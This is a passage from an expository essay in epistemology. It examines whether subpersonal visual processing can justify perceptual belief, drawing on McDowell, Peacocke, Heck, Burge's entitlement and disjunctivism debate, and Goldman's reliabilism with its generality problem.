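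The same arrangement of surfaces can look different ways. Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist, noticed that we can see the same figure as a square or as a regular diamond. A square tile has four lines of symmetry, two joining the midpoints of opposite sides and two joining opposite corners. According to Peacocke, someone who sees the tile as a square sees it as symmetrical about the lines through its sides, while someone who sees it as a diamond sees it as symmetrical about the lines through its corners. The surfaces can be in the same places both times, so he added a further layer of nonconceptual content for perceived symmetries and similar features.

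The difference affects what it is reasonable to believe. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, counts "square" and "regular diamond" as different concepts because someone could rationally judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond. If someone sees the tile as right-angled and symmetrical about the lines through its corners, her experience makes it rational to judge "That's a regular diamond" but not "That's a square". She need not know why the step from experience to judgment is a good one, just as people can reason validly without knowing any logical theory. But there must be an explanation, and here it is the geometrical fact that a four-sided figure with those features must be a regular diamond.

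Peacocke also argues from the way people learn such concepts. Suppose a child is learning what a pyramid is by looking at one. Her experience must give her good enough reason to apply the concept, or she could not learn it by looking. But the experience cannot already involve the concept, because she does not have it yet. McDowell could reply that her experience involves a different concept, which she would express by pointing and saying "that shape". The argument then depends on whether concepts of this kind can capture everything we see.

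### More shades than concepts

In the best-known test, Evans asked whether we really have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. A person comparing two paint samples may see that they differ slightly, even though she would call both dark green and has no narrower concept for either.

McDowell replies that she does have a concept of the shade, since she can look at a sample and think "that shade". In his view, the concept is a short-lived ability to recognise the shade. He requires it to outlast the experience, if only briefly, because he doubts that a capacity she had only while looking would be conceptual. With only that capacity, she would be like the man in Wittgenstein's example who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it.

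Peacocke cites Diana Raffman's observation that people can discriminate far more shades than they can remember and identify. If a woman looks at two samples of similar shades, and someone takes both away and then brings one back, she may be unable to say which it is. By McDowell's test she had no concept of either shade, yet she saw the difference between them. Peacocke adds that a better memory would not save McDowell's proposal. Nobody can recognise a shade on first seeing it, but it already looks a particular way. Someone whose memory for shades failed completely could still match samples side by side.

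McDowell could drop the requirement that the concept persist. Peacocke has no objection to a concept that lasts only while a person is looking at the shade, but he thinks that what makes it that concept is partly how the shade looks to her, so the concept cannot explain what it is for the shade to look that way.

Sonia Sedivy, who sides with McDowell, accepts the fact about memory but draws a different lesson from it. In *Nonconceptual Epicycles* (2006), she notes that on a walk through an autumn forest she cannot keep the detail of what she sees even for the instant she looks away. If the experience were a picture in her head, she should be able to keep it a moment longer. She concludes that experience involves the leaves and their colours themselves, so the detail goes when they are out of view. This may well explain the loss, but it does not show that experience involves concepts, because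 someone who believes in nonconceptual content can also accept that experience involves the things seen.

Kelly (2001), in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience*, thinks fineness of grain was never the important point. Part of his office wall is in shadow. The whole wall looks the same shade of white, but the shadowed part still looks different from the rest. "That colour" applies equally to both parts, so no colour concept, however fine, can capture the difference. A conceptualist could add concepts for the lighting and whatever else affects how the wall looks, but Kelly doubts the list would ever be complete.

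Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, reports that most philosophers now think McDowell has lost this part of the debate, though Settegast defends him. The argument makes it hard to believe that every detail of experience has a matching concept, but it does not yet show that the unmatched details can justify anything.

### How a look can support a belief

Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, gives a simple reason to think that nonconceptual experiences can give reasons for beliefs. Suppose that someone could have an experience that represents a tile as square without having the concept of a square. The experience would be nonconceptual, but it could have the same content as the belief that the tile is square. If the experience is accurate, the belief is true. Whether a state is conceptual depends on what its subject needs in order to be in it, but whether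 one state implies another depends on what each represents. Davidson's objection that sensations cannot stand in logical relations to beliefs was about sensations with no content.

In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, Heck (2000) concedes that McDowell's objections defeat some versions of Evans's idea but argues that they do not defeat all. Heck's later paper, *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, separates two claims that the debate had run together. The state view is that people can have experiences without the matching concepts, and the content view is that experiences and beliefs have different kinds of content. Heck accepts both but admits that the argument from shades supports only the state view, which is all that Byrne's reply assumes.

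The content view needs other support. Beliefs have parts that we can recombine, so someone who can think that the cup is yellow and that the jug is blue can normally also think that the cup is blue, and can deny any of these things. Maps don't work like this, since no map of Boston is the negation of another. Heck suspects that visual experience is more like a map than a set of sentences, but insists that this is a question for psychology.

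If so, it is harder to see how an experience could support a belief, because the belief cannot have the same content as the experience. Scenario content suggests an answer. In every arrangement that fits the woman's experience, the cup is nearer than the jug. Her belief that the cup is nearer is therefore true whenever her experience is correct, even if no part of the experience corresponds to the word "nearer".

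McDowell's premise thus looks too strong if a rational relation is only a matter of implying something or making it probable. But having a reason must involve more than such a relation. Suppose a state of the woman's visual system represents the cup as nearer a moment before she is aware of anything. That state also implies that the cup is nearer, and nothing said so far explains why it gives her no reason while her experience does.

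### The subject's own reason

McDowell's explanation is that a reason must be the subject's own. He objects that Peacocke separates the reasons for which someone thinks as she does from the reasons she can give. A philosopher who had mastered Peacocke's theory might cite the nonconceptual content of her experience as a reason for her belief, but most people have never heard of the theory. McDowell also holds that any reason a person can give must be conceptual.

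Byrne accepts for the sake of argument that people must be able to give their reasons, and replies that they can. Someone who is asked why she thinks a tile is square can say "Because it looks square". She needs the concept of a square to say this, but she already needed it to judge that the tile is square. It does not follow that she needed it to have the experience. Peacocke adds that she could say "Because it looks that way". The words "that way" express a concept, but they can refer to something that is not conceptual, just as "that cup" refers to something that is not made of words.

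Bill Brewer, another conceptualist, objects that the perceiver would then need a roundabout argument. She would have to notice that she is in a certain kind of state, know that such states are a reason to believe that something is square, and conclude that she has a reason. Peacocke agrees that this would be unacceptable but denies that he is committed to it. In his view, the perceiver moves from seeing the tile in a certain way to judging that it is square, and both the experience and the judgement are about the tile. She has to think about her experience only if she wants to assess whether the step was a good one.

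These replies satisfy McDowell's demand for the subject's own reasons without accepting his conclusion about concepts. They also depend on a conscious look that the subject can point to. The woman has nothing similar to point to for the state that came a moment before her experience.

McDowell moved some way towards his critics when he stopped treating experience as propositional. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) recounts that in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" he also gave up the view that an experience's content must include everything the experience lets us know without inference. His example was a birdwatcher who sees at once that a bird is a cardinal. A companion who cannot identify cardinals may have an experience with the same content. McDowell still calls that content conceptual, because each aspect of it is in a form that the perceiver could pick out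 and put into a judgement. The 2019 article argues that he should have kept his first account of conceptual content.

After this change, both sides accept that an experience can support a claim without having the form of a claim, but they still disagree about animals. Peacocke thinks that a cat can see a surface at a certain distance in the same sense that an adult human can, while McDowell grants the cat only something analogous. This disagreement matters a good deal for what cats are like, but much less for whether the woman's experience justifies her belief about the cup.

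### Where this leaves the processing

Neither Peacocke nor Heck counts the computation of depth among a perceiver's reasons. Peacocke says that the contents he describes belong to the conscious, personal level, and Heck takes the question to be about conscious states that can serve as reasons. Processing still affects which reasons she has, because it affects what she experiences. If her visual system had picked out the other pair of symmetries in the tile, she would have had a reason to judge that it was a diamond. But on this view, which reliabilists would not accept, the same experience would give two people the same reason even if their visual systems produced it by different computations and one computation went wrong far more often.

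It is also unclear why consciousness should determine whether a state can give reasons. Heck describes someone who finds one object where her mental map places another. She revises the map, and Heck sees no reason to deny that the revision is rational, although the map has no conceptual content. She might well revise it without being aware of it. If the revision is still rational in that case, Peacocke and Heck need some other ground for excluding the computation that makes the cup look nearer than the jug.

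## Burge: perceptual states warrant belief without the perceiver grasping why

Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, holds that the woman's belief that the cup is nearer owes its good standing partly to a process that starts when light reaches her retinas, and that she need not know anything about that process. He agrees with McDowell that the process gives her no reason for her belief. Unlike McDowell, Peacocke and Heck, he also denies that her conscious experience is a reason. But he thinks a belief can be in good standing without a reason.

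### Warrant without reasons

In "Perceptual Entitlement" (2003), Burge used "warrant" as the general term for whatever gives a belief good epistemic standing. He divided it into justification, which in his narrow sense is warrant by reasons, and entitlement, which is warrant that a thinker can have without being able to understand or state it. The woman has a justification if she works out from this morning's measurements that the cup is nearer, but an entitlement if she believes it just from looking.

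Burge, in *Entitlement* (2020), describes a reason as something that could be a step in reasoning, and so could help explain why a conclusion deserves belief. Only a proposition, something in the form of a claim, can be such a step. A perception can be accurate or inaccurate, as a portrait can, but it is not a proposition and so cannot be a step in reasoning. McDowell also stopped treating perceptions as propositional but continued to count them as reasons, so he and Burge now disagree about what a reason has to be.

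If a friend asks the woman why she thinks the cup is nearer, she can say that it looks nearer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge counts such an answer as a partial justification. But he thinks her belief was warranted before she answered, and would have been warranted even if she had been too young to answer.

In 2003 Burge held that justification requires a thinker to be able to bring her reasons to consciousness. By 2020 he had dropped this requirement because he thought there could be what he calls modular reasons, which operate in someone's psychology although she can never consciously think them. He doesn't say that the visual system contains any, and its perceptual states would not qualify because they are not propositional.

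### Why a perception warrants more than a daydream

If the woman vividly imagined a cup nearer than a jug, that would not entitle her to believe anything about the table. Burge explains this difference between seeing and imagining by what makes each the kind of state it is. He defends anti-individualism, the view that what most mental states represent depends partly on relations between the thinker and things outside her. A type of visual state represents one thing as nearer than another partly because states of that type have a history of causal interactions with nearer and farther things, including some accurate representation of them. Imagining has no such direct tie to accuracy. In an interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge presents his view of perception as a framework that perceptual psychologists had assumed but not spelled out.

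A rabbit may have a state that represents danger because it has sometimes detected real danger, even though most of its alarms are false. So Burge adds that a type of perceptual state must be reliable in the normal environment, meaning the one that explains what the state represents, and that this reliability must not be accidental. Silins, in *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* (2012), imagines a guardian angel who keeps altering the world to match what a person's perceptions represent. The person's perceptions would then be reliable, but on Burge's account this reliability would not contribute to the person's entitlement.

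When these conditions hold, a person can keep her entitlement even in surroundings that mislead her. If someone secretly seats the woman at a stereoscope, her visual system still works as well as before, but her belief is false. Burge calls this brute error because neither she nor her visual system is at fault, and he thinks she is still entitled to her belief. He would deny her the entitlement if her visual system had malfunctioned, even if her belief happened to be true.

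Hamid Vahid objected that Burge's account rules out perceptual beliefs that come from a properly functioning system but lack warrant. Altschul, Brueckner and Buford (2014), in *Vahid, Burge, and Perceptual Entitlement*, reply that the account allows many such cases. The rabbit seems to be one such case. Its danger detector may work as it should, since a false alarm harms a rabbit less than a missed fox does, but it is too unreliable to entitle the rabbit to believe that a fox is near.

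McDowell contrasts excuses with reasons, and Burge agrees that an excuse is not enough to warrant a belief, since people can be blameless for believing a superstition they grew up with. But an entitlement, in Burge's sense, is more than an excuse, because it requires a competence that tends to produce true beliefs and does so for good explanatory reasons. If Burge is right, McDowell was wrong to assume that anything short of a rational relation can only excuse a belief.

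Burge's argument for the reliability condition is less secure. He says that warrant must help make a belief knowledge and can never prevent it from being knowledge. If an unreliable competence could provide warrant, he argues, that warrant could prevent a true belief from being knowledge. An opponent can reply that the unreliability prevents this, and that the warrant is merely insufficient for knowledge. Someone who thinks a thoroughly deceived person can have reasonable beliefs need not accept that every warrant comes from a reliable source.

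### What belongs to the woman and what to her visual system

Black print outdoors can reflect ten times as much light as white paper does indoors, yet the print looks black and the paper white in both places. Psychologists call this lightness constancy. Burge thinks perception begins with such constancies, because the system now represents a feature of the page rather than merely reacting to the light. Burge (2014) explains in *Reply to Block* that the earliest states in the process carry information about the surroundings but are neither accurate nor inaccurate. A signal that only registers the 10.6 arcminutes of disparity would presumably be one of these states.

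So Burge and McDowell agree that some of the processing represents nothing, but they disagree about the states it produces. McDowell thinks these states have only "as if" content, whereas Burge thinks that perceptual psychologists study states that really represent the world, and that most of these are also perceptions by the whole animal. Burge counts a perception as the individual's when it is integrated with what the whole individual does, such as turning her head or freezing at a threat. The perception need not be conscious. People with blindsight can reach for an object they say they cannot see and open their hands to fit its size, and Burge takes this to be evidence of unconscious perception by the person.

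The warrant also belongs to the perceiver. In Burge's view, only states that could be knowledge, such as beliefs, can have warrant. Perceptions and earlier states of the visual system cannot be knowledge, so they are neither warranted nor unwarranted, although they can meet a similar standard by being reliable. The visual system therefore has no justification to pass on to her.

Burge still counts the processing as part of the perceiver's warrant. He identifies her entitlement with the whole sequence from the registration of light, through the perception, to the belief, rather than with the perceptual state alone. The sequence must come from a reliable and well-functioning competence. On this account, subpersonal processing can be part of what makes a person's belief warranted without being a reason for anyone.

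Strictly, the belief about the cup goes a little beyond what Burge calls a perceptual belief. He reserves that term for beliefs that attribute only what the perceptual system itself attributes, such as shape, size, colour and motion. Scientists have to find out what belongs on this list, but Burge doubts that it includes playing cards or X-ray machines. It may not include cups either. The woman's visual system may represent a body of a certain shape at a certain distance, and a learned association may supply the thought that it is a cup. Burge allows that she can still be entitled to the belief if the association is reliable and suitably connected to cups.

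### The charge against disjunctivism

According to Burge, the woman who sees the cup and the woman at the stereoscope have the same perceptual warrant. McDowell, an epistemological disjunctivist, denies this. He thinks that someone who sees that the cup is nearer has a warrant that guarantees the truth of her belief, and that someone with a matching illusion lacks it, even if she could not tell the difference. Conant (2025) notes in *Resolute Disjunctivism* that McDowell has offered the view as a way to restate the main point of Kant's criticism of the Cartesian conception of experience. The view is appealing because, if even the best perception gives no better warrant than an illusion would, it is hard to see how perception alone could give anyone knowledge.

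In "Disjunctivism and Perceptual Psychology" (2005), Burge argued that disjunctivism conflicts with science. His main premise, which he calls the proximality principle, is that the same stimulation of a perceiver's sense organs will produce the same type of perceptual state, as long as her psychology is held constant and nothing malfunctions or interferes. Burge thinks psychologists need something like this principle because they explain perceptions by regular transformations of sensory input. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, gives the example of a chair 15 metres away and a larger one 20 metres away. Without landmarks, a person standing still cannot tell them apart, since binocular depth perception is poor beyond about 10 metres. Her visual system's built-in biases produce one interpretation, and they would produce the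 same one whichever chair was there.

Goldhaber sets out Burge's argument as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The same stimulation can lead to a successful perception or to an illusion.
2. The same stimulation produces the same type of perceptual state.
3. Successful perceptions and illusions share no type of perceptual state.

The first two claims imply that a perception and an illusion share a type if the stimulation is the same, which contradicts the third. Burge keeps the first because it is common sense and the second because he thinks the science depends on it. So he rejects the third, the claim he defines as disjunctivism.

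Burge can be an anti-individualist and still classify perceptual states by what happens at the retina, because he uses the environment and the stimulation to explain different things. A long history of dealings with the environment explains why a type of state represents nearness. Given that history, the present stimulation explains why the woman is in a state of that type now, whether or not there is a cup. *Disjunctivism and Cartesian Idealization* (2022) traces the whole dispute between Burge and McDowell to Burge's willingness, and McDowell's refusal, to idealise the mind as a self-contained system.

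### McDowell's reply and the free throw

In "Tyler Burge on Disjunctivism" (2010), McDowell answered that he had never accepted the third claim. The two women may well share a perceptual state, but it does not follow that they share an epistemic position. Similarly, a perfect forgery may have the same paper and ink as a genuine banknote, but it is not legal tender.

McDowell also accused Burge of misunderstanding fallibility. Burge had argued that because perception can go wrong, even a successful perception is of a type that could have been mistaken, so its warrant cannot guarantee truth. McDowell compared perception to a basketball player's ability to make free throws. The player sometimes misses, but she still has an ability to put the ball in the basket, and when she exercises it successfully, the ball goes in. Similarly, perception could be a fallible capacity whose successful exercises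 rule out error.

In "Disjunctivism Again" (2011), Burge replied that a gust of wind could have blown any successful shot off course. This is true if we describe the throw only as the launching of a ball, but not if we describe it as one that goes in. Goldhaber concludes that fallibility does not force us to choose either description, which seems right. The analogy defends McDowell's view from one objection but gives Burge no reason to adopt the view.

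Burge's more troublesome objection was that nobody reasons as if perceptual warrant were immune to counter-evidence. If a friend falsely tells the woman that she is looking into a stereoscope, she ought to become less confident, even though she is seeing a cup. Goldhaber answers for the disjunctivist that the false information makes it irrational for her to use her warrant but does not destroy it. When she learns that her friend was joking, she can again rely on what she sees. Burge would say that the joke defeated her warrant and that learning of it removed the defeater. Both accounts imply that she should respond the same way at every stage, so our practice of giving way to counter-evidence cannot be used to decide between them.

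### The subsystem and the perceiver

In 2011, Burge objected mainly to McDowell's treatment of the science. McDowell had said that perceptual psychology was irrelevant to his way of classifying perceptual states, and Burge took this to show that McDowell was unfamiliar with the field and had seriously misunderstood it. Burge also repeated his charge that McDowell over-intellectualises perception.

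In his second reply, McDowell (2013) said that he and Burge were using "the perceptual system" for different things. Burge includes perceptions that belong to the whole individual. McDowell thinks that we can isolate a smaller, subpersonal system within this one, and that computation fully explains the smaller system's states. He had this smaller system in mind when he agreed with Dennett that the visual system is a syntactic engine. The woman at the table is not a syntactic engine, and her seeing the cup is more than an output of the smaller system.

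This makes McDowell's position clearer, but it only partly answers Burge, who thinks that psychologists explain the perceptions of people and animals, not just the outputs of a subsystem inside them. McDowell could accept that psychologists classify the woman's own perceptions by stimulation and still say that this is one correct classification among others, and that it omits what she is in a position to know.

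Goldhaber defends this answer by looking at how psychologists work. They identify perceptual states from what people report and what people and animals can tell apart, and look for the rules by which stimulation produces those states. They do not need to ask whether a state puts someone in a position to know. For example, an Ames room is distorted so that it looks rectangular from one viewpoint. A psychologist may describe an observer's visual system as working correctly there even though it gets the room's shape wrong. Goldhaber compares the psychologists' work to explaining a calculator's electronics without explaining why its answers are mathematically correct. He also notes that Burge himself wrote in 2011 that psychologists do not use notions of warrant.

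Burge's definition still excludes any fundamental, explanatory kind shared only by a perception and its matching illusions. Goldhaber sees no reason for a disjunctivist to deny that such a kind exists. The perception and the illusion both make it appear that the cup is nearer, and this explains why the perceiver may be unable to tell which state she is in.

Subotić (2023), in *Misfiring*, agrees that psychologists and philosophers of perception are explaining different things. Subotić uses this point to defend a view that Burge also criticizes, John Campbell's view that seeing is a relation to an object.

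Goldhaber is less convincing when he suggests that research on illusions casts doubt on the proximality principle itself. He mentions identical grey patches that look different against different backgrounds. But Burge's principle concerns all the stimulation a perceiver receives, which changes with the background. The argument about classification does not depend on this suggestion, because McDowell can distinguish perceptions from illusions for his purposes even if psychologists group them together for theirs.

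The same argument creates a difficulty for Burge's own theory. If psychologists do not study warrant, their results cannot show that warrant comes from a reliable competence or that it comes from being in touch with a fact. Psychologists can find out how reliable a visual system is and in what surroundings, but Burge needs a philosophical argument to connect this with what anyone is entitled to believe.

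### Silins on the missing argument

Silins finds no sufficient argument of this kind in the 2003 paper. He accepts that perception can warrant a belief without help from other beliefs, so the woman does not first need evidence that her eyes are working. But this shows only what the warrant does not depend on. Burge inferred from it that a perception must warrant beliefs through its own nature, and that the relevant part of that nature is its reliable connection with the world. Silins points out that philosophers who give reliability no role also accept that perception can warrant a belief without such help.

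Burge also argued that his theory best explains why accidental reliability does not give warrant. Silins replies that McDowell's view explains this at least as well. On that view, warrant comes from seeing that something is so, which by its nature is never mistaken. Silins rejects the view as too demanding, since it gives the woman at the stereoscope no perceptual warrant. But he does not think Burge has justified rejecting it, because Burge relies on the claim that a perceiver can be deceived and still have perceptual warrant, which is what McDowell denies.

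Another rival theory ties reliability more closely to the nature of perception than Burge does. Someone may perceive a shade of blue that is new to her, so no single representation of a shade has to be reliable. Silins suggests that such a representation might still essentially belong to a generally reliable range. In 2020, Burge objected that Silins had given no argument that whole ranges of perception must be reliable. A person can have the ability to shoot a basketball but shoot erratically, and scientists have to investigate how reliable a perceptual ability is. This is a fair reason to doubt Silins's suggestion, but it doesn't rule out McDowell's theory.

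Silins also asks why perceptual beliefs do not warrant themselves. A belief taken directly from a perception gets its content from the same relations to the world, so it should have the same sort of reliability. If that reliability explains how the perception warrants the belief, it is unclear why the belief could not warrant itself. Burge's later formulation seems to answer this. If the entitlement is the sequence that leads from the registration of light to the belief, the belief is the last step and cannot replace the earlier ones.

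Silins's worry about consciousness has no similar repair, because Burge accepts the consequence that troubles Silins. Suppose someone with blindsight had visual states as reliable as the woman's and formed beliefs from them just as directly. On Burge's account, that person could be equally entitled to those beliefs despite having no visual experience. Silins takes this to favour theories on which conscious experience helps provide the warrant. Burge replies that nobody has explained how the way an experience feels could, by itself, lead a person towards knowledge. He adds that the beliefs of actual people with blindsight may have too little support to be warranted.

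### Infants, animals and McDowell's answer

Burge's most persuasive argument is about perceivers who cannot give reasons. In a 1960 experiment that Subotić describes, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk built a "visual cliff" from a patterned surface joined to a sheet of clear acrylic, with the floor at least a foot below. Each infant started on the patterned side, and a caregiver called from the far end of the clear side. Infants who could crawl tended to stay off the clear part, even after patting it and finding it solid. Later experimenters tested other animals, including rats, kittens, pigs and day-old chicks, and most species avoided the drop too.

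These infants have no concept of reliability or of a perceptual state, so they cannot think that their perceptions are reliable. Burge still finds it obvious that young children have warranted perceptual beliefs, for example that a body is moving. If they have no reasons for these beliefs, they must have another kind of warrant. Silins noticed a gap in Burge's 2003 version of this argument. Under the definitions Burge used then, a child might have a warrant that was neither a justification nor an entitlement, because she could tell that she was in a certain perceptual state without knowing that it warranted anything. Silins still thought the conclusion was true, since infants cannot tell that they are in such a state. Burge's later definitions close the gap because they classify every warrant by whether it draws on a reason.

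The experiment shows less than the argument requires. Avoiding the clear side is good evidence that infants perceive depth, but not that they have beliefs about it, let alone warranted ones. Some later researchers suspect that infants are judging how well a surface suits their physical abilities, rather than showing a fear of heights. Whether an infant knows that there is a drop depends partly on what we count as knowledge.

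McDowell answers the charge of over-intellectualising differently for people who can talk and for animals and infants who can't. He thinks Burge exaggerates what a speaker needs. She only has to be able to credit herself with seeing that the cup is nearer, which McDowell says takes little sophistication. She does not have to infer her belief from her experience or discuss the conditions that would defeat her warrant. This answer works well for ordinary adults and for children who can already say "I can see it".

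Infants and animals cannot say this, and McDowell does not claim that they have reasons. His account of knowledge as a standing in the space of reasons covers what rational subjects know. He borrows a distinction from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer between having a world and merely living in an environment. *World and Subject* connects this distinction with McDowell's insistence that the ability to tell things apart is not yet a conceptual ability. A chick can tell a drop from solid ground, and that ability guides it well, but the chick cannot take the drop as a reason to believe anything.

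This is consistent, but it leaves McDowell with two accounts where Burge has one. An infant and her mother may compute depth in much the same way, and the reliability of that process helps to explain why both are usually right about where things are. If the infant's beliefs have some good standing because of this, it would be strange for her to lose it by learning to talk. McDowell could reply that learning a language transforms her perception, so that the mother's beliefs have a different kind of standing, not the infant's kind with reasons added. He would then have to explain why the old source of warrant plays no role in the mother's knowledge, although the process still operates just as reliably.

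Anyone who thinks infants know things about their surroundings therefore has good reason to accept something like entitlement, and to think adults have it too. But they need not accept the rest of Burge's theory. He insists that reliability warrants a belief only when it comes from a well-functioning competence with the right history, and they may wonder why reliability is not enough by itself.

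## Reliabilism: the process that produces a belief settles whether it is justified

Alvin Goldman thinks that reliability can be enough to justify a belief. On his theory, process reliabilism, the woman's belief that the cup is nearer is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. She does not need a reason for the belief, and the process does not need the sort of history that Burge requires. Goldman rejects McDowell's first premise, that whatever justifies a belief bears a rational relation to it. He could accept all the others, because a computation of depth that has only "as if" content can still be right nineteen times out of twenty.

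### What good causes have in common

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) tried to say when a belief is justified without using terms like "knows" or "has grounds", which already imply an epistemic evaluation. He began with beliefs that seem unjustified even though they are necessarily true or follow from justified beliefs. Someone may believe a difficult theorem, which is a necessary truth, because of a confused argument. Or she may believe something that one of her justified beliefs implies, but only because she wants it to be true.

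Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes or sustains a belief. McDowell could agree so far, since this is close to the ordinary point that a thinker must base her belief on her good reasons. But Goldman also asked what distinguishes good causes from bad ones. Guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to truth. Degrees of justification seem to follow the same pattern. A man who gets a good look at a mountain goat 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is a mountain goat than a man who glimpses it in the distance, and beliefs formed from distant glimpses are more often wrong.

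A process, in Goldman's sense, takes certain states as inputs and gives beliefs as outputs. It has to be a repeatable type, because a single event in someone's brain happens only once and has no success rate. In the simplest version,

reliability of a process = true beliefs it produces ÷ all beliefs it produces

Goldman did not say exactly how high this ratio must be, or whether it should include beliefs that the process would have produced in other circumstances. He thought our ordinary idea of justification is vague on both points. But it clearly does not require a perfect record, so a justified belief can be false.

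The ratio is unfair to reasoning, which cannot be expected to reach true conclusions from false premises. Goldman therefore separated belief-independent processes, which have no beliefs among their inputs, from belief-dependent ones, which have some. The computation of depth from disparity is presumably belief-independent. The woman uses a belief-dependent process if she works out from this morning's measurements that the cup is nearer. Such a process is conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. The definition then has three clauses:

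1. A belief is justified if it comes directly from a reliable belief-independent process.
2. A belief is justified if it comes directly from a conditionally reliable belief-dependent process, and the beliefs that went into that process are justified.
3. No other belief is justified.

Because the second clause can be applied repeatedly, the definition can count a belief as justified even when it is more likely to be false than true. For example, if a visual belief is followed by thirteen inferences, each of the fourteen steps has a 95% chance of being right, and any mistake makes the conclusion false, then the conclusion has a 0.95¹⁴ chance of being true, or about 49%. Goldman replied that he was describing our ordinary notion of justification, which people had formed without noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory might avoid it.

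Goldman counted only operations inside the nervous system as belief-forming processes, whether or not they are conscious, so subpersonal processing can affect whether a belief is justified. He wanted to assess how well a person handles the stimulation that reaches her, and she is unaware of most of that processing. Two people could therefore have the same visual experience and form the same belief, but only one of them be justified, because the other's visual system used a much less reliable computation.

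### A belief formed at dusk

The woman comes back to the table at dusk and, before turning on the lamp, again believes that the cup is nearer than the jug. Let us say that 950 of her last 1,000 visual beliefs were true, that she formed 100 of the 1,000 in poor light, and that 70 of those were true. Let us also say that a justified belief must come from a process that is at least 90% reliable. Her belief belongs to all of these types:

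| Type of process | Reliability | Is her belief justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 95% | Yes |
| Vision in poor light | 70% | No |
| The process exactly as it occurred this once | 100% if the belief is true, 0% if it is false | Only if it is true |

Goldman's definition doesn't specify which row to use. This is the generality problem. A broad type like "vision" makes the dusk belief as justified as one formed at noon, although the dusk belief seems less justified. With the narrowest type, a belief is justified exactly when it is true. Goldman saw the problem in 1979 and said that we ordinarily classify processes broadly. He also suggested that a relevant process must be able to take inputs with any content, which would exclude "believing whatever the Pope asserts". But that restriction doesn't settle whether to use "vision" or "vision in poor light".

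Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argued that this leaves the theory radically incomplete. Their example was a woman who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief is an instance of vision, but also of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although the obstruction here is glass. They asked for a rule that would identify the relevant type in every case without first checking which type gave the desired answer. The rule also had to give plausible verdicts and remain reliabilist in spirit. If the only two types were "belief based on good evidence" and "belief based on bad evidence", for example, evidence rather than reliability would explain why a belief was justified.

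In his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*, Goldman suggested using the narrowest type of process that was causally operative in producing the belief. Conee and Feldman objected to a version in which every causally relevant feature of the input helps define the type. A man might see an elm leaf with distinctive notches along its edge, count the notches, divide by six, get nine, and conclude that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves like that, so a type narrow enough to include the leaf's exact look will always yield a true belief. This version would therefore count his belief as no less justified than a botanist's.

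Conee and Feldman also did not think that psychology would pick out one type. A pot of water boiling at sea level is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling. All three descriptions are physically real, and which is best depends on what we want to explain. Conee and Feldman called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Two later proposals nevertheless appeal to the details of subpersonal processing for a solution.

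### Beebe's statistical solution

*Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson 2013) sets out and then criticises James Beebe's 2004 proposal, which has two stages. The first uses Marr's distinction between the problem an information-processing system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. For Beebe, every member of a relevant type must solve the same problem by the same algorithm, in a system with the same basic cognitive capacities, though the physical machinery may vary. This rules out "vision" as a relevant type, since people use vision to solve many different problems.

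What remains for the dusk belief might be "judging which of two things is nearer by this particular way of combining cues". But there are still many narrower types, such as the same process on a Wednesday. In the second stage, Beebe divides the type by any feature that changes how likely its outputs are to be true, and stops when no such feature is left. Say that the woman has made 200 judgements of depth in this way:

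- In good light she made 160, of which 152 were true (95%).
- In poor light, with the objects within two metres, she made 20, of which 18 were true (90%).
- In poor light, with the objects farther away, she made 20, of which 10 were true (50%).

Light affects how reliably she judges depth, and in poor light distance does too. If the day of the week does not, the relevant type of process is her way of judging depth in poor light within two metres. That process is 90% reliable, so her belief about the cup is just about justified.

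But we can divide those last 20 judgements once more, into the 18 that were true and the 2 that were false. Beebe's rule requires this division because it changes the probability of truth. The dusk belief then falls into a type that is 100% reliable if the belief is true and 0% reliable if it is false. Dutant and Olsson prove that this happens whenever the rule selects a type at all. Ignoring small differences in reliability doesn't help, because the reliability of a type that contains both true and false beliefs always differs by at least 50 percentage points from that of either its true members or its false ones.

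Even if Beebe forbade any division that mentions whether the belief turned out to be true, his rule would still give the wrong result for someone who calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is usually right near maples, so "near maples" is a feature that raises his reliability without mentioning truth, and the rule makes his belief justified when he happens to be standing near one. Dutant and Olsson conclude that Beebe's method measures how likely this particular belief was to be true in its circumstances. Process reliabilists instead want to know how well a way of forming beliefs performs across many uses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls global reliability.

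They add that the rule may select more than one type. If someone misjudges depth only when the light is poor and the object is far away, a judgement about a near object in good light belongs both to "good light" and to "near", and neither type includes the other. This problem seems less serious than the collapse into truth. Under Beebe's rule, no further feature can change the reliability of either type, so both are as reliable as the cases they share, and the verdict is the same whichever we choose. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues that a later attempt to repair Beebe's solution does no better.

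### Lyons's algorithms and parameters

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons also begins with algorithms but adds only factors that affect the processing itself. A child can multiply 7 by 8 by recalling a table or by adding 7 eight times, which are different algorithms that give the same answer. Psychologists already investigate such differences, for example between two ways of reading a word aloud. A parameter is a psychological variable that affects how an algorithm runs, according to some psychological law. Examples are how the person divides her attention and the amount of contrast in the retinal image. Two beliefs come from the same process if they come from the same algorithm with the same parameter values.

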